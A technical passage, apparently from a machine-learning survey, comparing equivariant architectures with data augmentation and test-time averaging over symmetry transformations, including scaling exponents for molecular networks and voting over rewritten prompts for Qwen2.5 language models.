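If data are the only limit, halving the error takes about 9.4 times as much data for the unconstrained network and 2.5 times as much for eSEN. If computation is the limit, it takes about 130 times as much computation for the unconstrained network and 5.6 times as much for eSEN. A fixed saving, such as each example counting as twelve, would change the constant B but leave β the same. Because the exponents differ, the equivariant network's advantage keeps growing for as long as the fitted formulas hold.

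But symmetry cannot be the whole explanation, because EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect the same rotations and their data exponents still range from 0.39 to 0.75. They differ in how much geometric detail they use, and eSEN scaled better with computation when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let it represent direction more finely. The increase from 0.31 for the unconstrained network to 0.39 for EGNN is a fairer indication of what symmetry alone adds, though these two networks also differ in other ways.

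The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with theory. Under Tahmasebi and Jegelka's kernel theory, removing the three dimensions of rotation would change the exponent for a large molecule only slightly. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that they have no theory for the larger change they measured. Every network in their study fitted on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, so it is unknown whether the same exponents hold for much larger networks.

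To test whether augmentation closes the gap, they also trained networks on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Without rotated copies, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted, and its error stopped following the formula. With rotated copies, its exponent was again about 0.14, the same as with fresh data. eSEN kept its steeper exponent on the same small data set, so the gap continued to widen as computation increased.

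Training on each example plus five rotated copies slightly improved the unconstrained network's data exponent. However, each training step took six times as much computation, and the exponent for computation did not change. Averaging over rotated copies at test time lowered the error by a constant factor, and additional copies soon stopped helping.

Brehmer and colleagues found a larger exponent for the number of weights in unconstrained networks than in equivariant ones. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the opposite, though they note that the tasks are not directly comparable. Augmentation therefore catches up with equivariance on some problems and with some architectures, but there is not yet a rule for predicting which.

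Wang's later results suggest that the answer also depends on what one measures. When trained on enough data, with rotated copies covering all orientations, the ordinary network had a lower average error than the equivariant network. But the difference between its output for a rotated scene and the rotated version of its output for the original scene was still roughly 400,000 times as large as the equivariant network's. An engineer who wants a low average error may not care about this. It matters more if a robot has to behave identically in every orientation, or if a system applies the network many times in a row and small discrepancies build up.

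### Can averaging replace an equivariant architecture?

In one case in Adly's experiment, averaging and a built-in symmetry are exactly the same. One network ran on all n rotated copies during training, and the loss depended on the average of its outputs. In the rerun, Adly also averaged over the copies at test time, and this network matched the equivariant one bit for bit at every stage of training because the two perform the same calculation. The match does not extend to networks such as group convolutions, which also keep track of poses in their inner layers.

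When Adly tested the network on single points without averaging, it did not reach 80% accuracy at any size in the main experiment with three or more petals. This is weak evidence against augmentation, because training had required only the average over the copies to be right, so the output for a single copy could be wrong. Adly did not test ordinary augmentation, which penalises the error on each copy separately.

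Averaging requires running the network once for every transformation in the average, which an equivariant architecture may avoid. Exact invariance can require averaging over the whole group. For example, suppose a function is 1 at one input x₀ and 0 everywhere else, and that only the identity leaves x₀ unchanged. A weighted average of the function's transformed versions then equals w(g) at gx₀, where w(g) is the weight on the transformation g. This average is invariant only if all the weights are equal, so none of them can be zero.

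Approximate invariance requires far fewer transformations than exact invariance. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025) proves that the number needed for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of |G|. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) applies this to language models. For example, the points in a network of 20 can be numbered in 20! ways, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The numbering doesn't affect the correct answer to a question about the network, but it often changes a model's answer.

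Let F be the model's output, such as its score for each possible answer, and let F̄ be the average of F over all the rewritings. For a random set of m rewritings, the average F̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖F̂ − F̄‖ ≤ (8/3) √(ln(|G|/δ)/m) ‖F − F̄‖.

The double bars denote the root-mean-square size over all the ways of writing the original question. For the 20 points and δ = 0.05, about 1,290 rewritings guarantee that the error falls by at least half.

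That number is large because the same set has to work for every possible model at once. For a single model, each random rewriting gives an independent sample of the outputs that make up F̄, so averaging m of them reduces the expected squared error to exactly 1/m of its original value, however large the group is. The error itself therefore typically falls as 1/√m, so four rewritings halve it. Tahmasebi and Weber measured this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the error stayed within about 10% of the 1/√m rule for every network size and task.

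The logarithm is unavoidable if one set has to serve every model. Suppose a question contains three statements, each of which can be worded as either "A is taller than B" or "B is shorter than A". This gives a group of eight rewritings. If the set contains only two rewritings, one that changes the first statement and one that changes the second, averaging over them does not help a model whose answer depends on the wording of the third. Any other set of two also leaves some dependence on the wording. The set therefore needs at least three rewritings, which is log₂ 8.

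### Averaging language models

The practical test compared asking a model the same question 16 times with asking it 16 rewritten versions of the question once each. In both cases, the most common answer was taken as the final answer. The table gives the accuracy for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with a single attempt for comparison.

| Task and model | One attempt | Same question 16 times | 16 rewritings |
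|---|---|---|---|
| Counting links among 24 points, 7B | 42% | 81% | 92% |
| Finding the tallest of 11 people, 7B | 51% | 79% | 99% |
| Counting one point's links among 16 points, 14B | 83% | 85% | 94% |
| Counting one point's links among 24 points, 7B | 44% | 40% | 38% |

Repeating the question removes random variation from the answer, but it doesn't show how the model would answer if the question were written differently. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no number of repetitions can make up for this in general. On a link-counting task, accuracy was 89% with 64 repetitions and 99.5% with 64 rewritings.

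Across 98 combinations of model, task and network size, rewriting brought a statistically clear gain in 24 and a clear loss in 3. Most of the gains came where the model's answer often changed with the wording and was already right fairly often. Voting over rewritings strengthens whichever answer is most common, even if it is wrong. On a loop-detection task, the models tended to detect a loop where there was none, however the question was written. For small networks without a loop, a single attempt gave this wrong answer 48% of the time, and the vote gave it 62%.

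Tahmasebi and Weber also tested voting without aligning the outputs. They reordered the four options of 500 multiple-choice science questions. The 7B model answered 91.8% correctly in the original order. Voting over 16 reorderings raised this to 94.6% when each vote counted for the option's content. When the votes counted for the letters A to D, without translating them back to the original order, accuracy was 24.4%, about the same as guessing.

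The rewritings must also preserve the meaning exactly. When another language model paraphrased the questions about links, only 67% of its paraphrases of the 24-point questions still described the same network. Voting over the correct paraphrases reached 87% accuracy, compared with 100% for exact renumberings.

Averaging at test time and augmentation during training can serve the same purpose. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a small transformer from scratch to count the links in a network, with every network written in one standard form. It was perfect on that form and 85% accurate on a random rewriting, and averaging over 16 rewritings raised this to 99.5%. When they trained the same transformer on random rewritings instead, it became invariant to them, and averaging gave no further improvement.
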